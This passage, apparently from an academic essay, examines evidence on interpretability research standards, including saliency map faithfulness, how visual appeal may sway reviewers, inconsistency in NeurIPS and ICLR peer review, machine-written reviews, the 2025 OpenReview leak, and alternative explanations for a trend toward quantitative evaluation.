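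However, an explanation that misses the site isn't necessarily wrong. SP1 attaches to stretches of DNA that are rich in the letters G and C, so a model could predict attachment from the overall share of those letters without locating the site. A faithful explanation of such a model would spread importance across the whole sequence. In the deletion test, the predictions for SP1 and TBP stayed high as the researchers masked the top-ranked positions, which is consistent with this possibility. The time-series benchmarks had the same weakness, because researchers knew which values were informative but not which ones the network used.

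In mechanistic interpretability, Lan and colleagues find that researchers still have no standard way to audit experiments. The common faults they list include choosing favourable examples, claiming a cause without an intervention, and leaving out sanity checks such as a comparison with a random model. Adebayo and colleagues had published their sanity checks eight years earlier. Lan and colleagues are arguing for a new reviewing platform and support their case with examples rather than a count, so the paper can't show how common these faults are. They also accept that researchers have not yet agreed on what good practice is. They suggest following the example of biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report for a microarray experiment.

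### Whether pictures persuade reviewers

Weak standards may survive partly because pictures are convincing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a striking image can make people feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the image is accurate. Saliency maps are one of their main examples. Many saliency methods emphasise edges, which also attract human attention, so the maps tend to match what people expect even when they reveal little about the network. A researcher who expects a network to look at the bird sees the bird's outline and has no reason to check further. Visual inspection also makes it easy for researchers to pick favourable examples, sometimes without noticing.

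They give another example involving feature visualisation. Suppose a neuron responds to random static, in which each pixel varies around grey. Grey is the most likely value for every pixel, so a search for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square. But real static is never close to plain grey. In an image of 10,000 pixels, each varying with a standard deviation of 1, the distance from the grey square is almost always close to

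$$\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$$

The visualisation would therefore look nothing like the images that activate the neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos show that pictures can mislead, but they did not measure how much a picture influences a researcher or a reviewer. The closest experiments concern ordinary graphs. Lin and Thornton (*Fooled by beautiful data*, 2021) found in three studies that people placed more trust in more beautiful graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications. In a fourth, they varied how beautiful and how misleading the graphs were, and only beauty affected trust. Reviewers have more time than most readers and are supposed to be critical, so the effect on them could be smaller.

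One reviewer of the infidelity paper cited its better-looking maps as evidence, while a reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objected to that paper's reliance on visual inspection. These remarks show that reviewers differ on how to treat appearance, but they don't show how better-looking maps affect a paper's chances of acceptance.

Jung and colleagues' study of ICLR submissions compares the number of figures and tables in a paper with the scores that reviewers gave for novelty in 2022 and 2023 and for contribution in 2025. The abstract links "balanced visual presentation" to acceptance, but the study's tests of figures don't use acceptance as an outcome.

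| Reviewers' score | Correlation with number of figures | Correlation with number of tables |
|---|---|---|
| Technical novelty | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Empirical novelty | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Contribution | −0.01 | 0.09 |

These correlations are tiny; a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The number of figures is also a poor measure of their appeal, since ten dull charts count for more than one beautiful saliency map. The study doesn't analyse interpretability papers separately, so it provides no evidence about whether attractive explanations help them get accepted.

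A direct test would be to show reviewers the same paper with different figures. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) repeated an earlier experiment on whether charts persuade people. They used a suitable control, showing some participants a chart and others an extra sentence with the same two quantities. For a saliency paper, some reviewers could see the test results beside a gallery of polished maps, and others the same results beside a few plain maps. If the gallery raised the paper's scores, its appearance would be a likely reason.

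### How much a review can show

Even a complete set of reviews is a noisy record of what reviewers want. In 2014, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference that year, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers that completed the process and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, whereas a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of them.

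Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to individual reviewers. They model the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

$$y_{i,j}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{i,j}$$

where $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the differences in generosity are removed, personal opinion accounts for 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or half of the variation.

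NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the result was similar. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review process.

These results suggest that the requests missing from one paper's reviews are weak evidence of what reviewers in general consider necessary. For example, if each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of asking for a comparison with an untrained model, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of them asks.

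Agreement between reviewers wouldn't prove them right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would be consistent but not correct, as would those of two committees that both favoured attractive maps. Judging papers, like judging explanations, lacks a ground truth, because nobody has an independent list of the papers that deserve acceptance. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* suggests that there may be "no objectively right answer" when judging a paper's quality.

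### What changed scores reveal

If authors' replies often persuaded reviewers, scores should rise after the discussion. Kargaran and colleagues compared reviewers' scores before and after the discussion for about 73,000 ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 81% of scores stayed the same and 17% rose. In 2025, 75% stayed the same and 23% rose. About 1% fell each year. Since most papers have several reviews, the average score still rose for 42% of papers in 2024 and 51% in 2025.

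The authors' new evidence may not have caused these rises. Many scores changed within an hour of ICLR releasing the reviews, when reviewers could see one another's opinions but authors had hardly had time to reply. Disagreement among reviewers fell by 9–10% over the discussion. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews, so they can't tell how much of the change came from authors rather than fellow reviewers. Nor can they establish why a revised paper improved. An unchanged score doesn't mean the review had no effect on the paper, because a reviewer may get the requested experiment and still leave the score alone.

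Jung and colleagues call the authors' response a decisive phase, but their correlations between reply length and acceptance can easily mislead. Longer replies went with more acceptances among low-scoring papers (a correlation of 0.20) and borderline ones (0.18), but with slightly fewer across all papers (−0.06). Low-scoring papers had the longest replies, and ICLR still rejected 93% of those papers. The groups are probably based on final scores, which are the ones OpenReview displays, so a paper whose score rose after a successful reply may already have left the low-scoring group.

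### Machine-written reviews and the 2026 leak

It has also become harder to tell whose opinion a review contains. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two detectors of machine-written text on all of the more than 75,000 submitted reviews. It told area chairs which reviews both detectors classed as written entirely by a language model, but its published account doesn't give the number. The detectors make mistakes, and ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

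Reviews written by language models make it harder to measure reviewers' standards by counting their requests. If the models habitually ask for more baselines or a user study, such requests will become more common even if human reviewers' views stay the same. Authors may still run the requested experiments, so machine-written reviews could improve the evidence in papers while making human reviewers appear stricter than they are.

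The OpenReview leak of November 2025 also damaged the review record for ICLR 2026. It exposed the people behind more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference, and one person posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. According to ICLR, people may have been exploiting the fault since 11 November, more than two weeks before the organisers learned of it. Any score that changed in that time could have changed under pressure. ICLR reset its reviews after the leak, so the public reviews for 2026 show only the original scores, whereas those from other years show only the final ones.

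### Other causes of the trend

Reviewers could have produced the trend that Nauta and colleagues found by rejecting more papers with only anecdotal evidence, even if nobody ran a new experiment. Suppose a conference receives 40 papers with only anecdotal evidence and 60 with quantitative tests. If it accepts a quarter of each group, 10 of the 25 accepted papers, or 40%, have only anecdotal evidence. If reviewers become stricter and the conference accepts 4 papers from the first group and 21 from the second, that share falls to 16%, although the submissions are the same. A survey of published papers can't distinguish this selection from an improvement in what authors submit.

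Authors may also add a test before submission because they expect reviewers to ask for it. That would be an effect of peer review, but the review thread would contain no request for the test.

New software is another possible cause, because toolkits let authors run evaluations such as deletion tests without programming them themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found 86 evaluation measures in 17 toolkits. Quantus, one of these toolkits, came out after 2020, so it can't explain the trend up to that year, but it may have contributed to later changes.

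The field was also changing. Nauta and colleagues found that papers applying or evaluating existing methods, instead of introducing new ones, became much more common in 2019 and 2020. These papers gave authors new tests to use and new criticisms to answer, whether or not a reviewer prompted them. Bricken and colleagues, for example, compared trained and random models in a report that never went through conference review. A shift towards types of explanation that are easier to score would also raise the share of quantitative papers, even if researchers working on each type evaluated their work as before.

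Each of these possible causes should leave a different pattern, so researchers could test them by coding several years of interpretability submissions to ICLR, including the rejected ones, and comparing the submitted and final versions. They would also need copies of the reviews from before the discussion, which Kargaran and colleagues saved for two years.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
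| Reviewers' requests | Tests appear after submission, mainly in papers whose reviewers asked for them |
| Stricter selection | Submissions stay the same, but the conference rejects more of the anecdotal ones |
| Authors anticipating reviewers | Tests appear in submissions more often than in the same researchers' unreviewed reports |
| New software | A test spreads soon after a toolkit includes it, in reviewed and unreviewed work |
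| A change in topics | The trend disappears among papers on the same type of explanation |

Even if new tests match what reviewers requested, the reviewers may have been asking for whatever was becoming popular. A randomised experiment would be more convincing. A conference could randomly choose some interpretability papers and ask their reviewers to name the control that the main claim most needs, while giving the other papers' reviewers the usual form. It could then compare the final versions of both sets of papers, including those it rejects. NeurIPS randomised part of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021.
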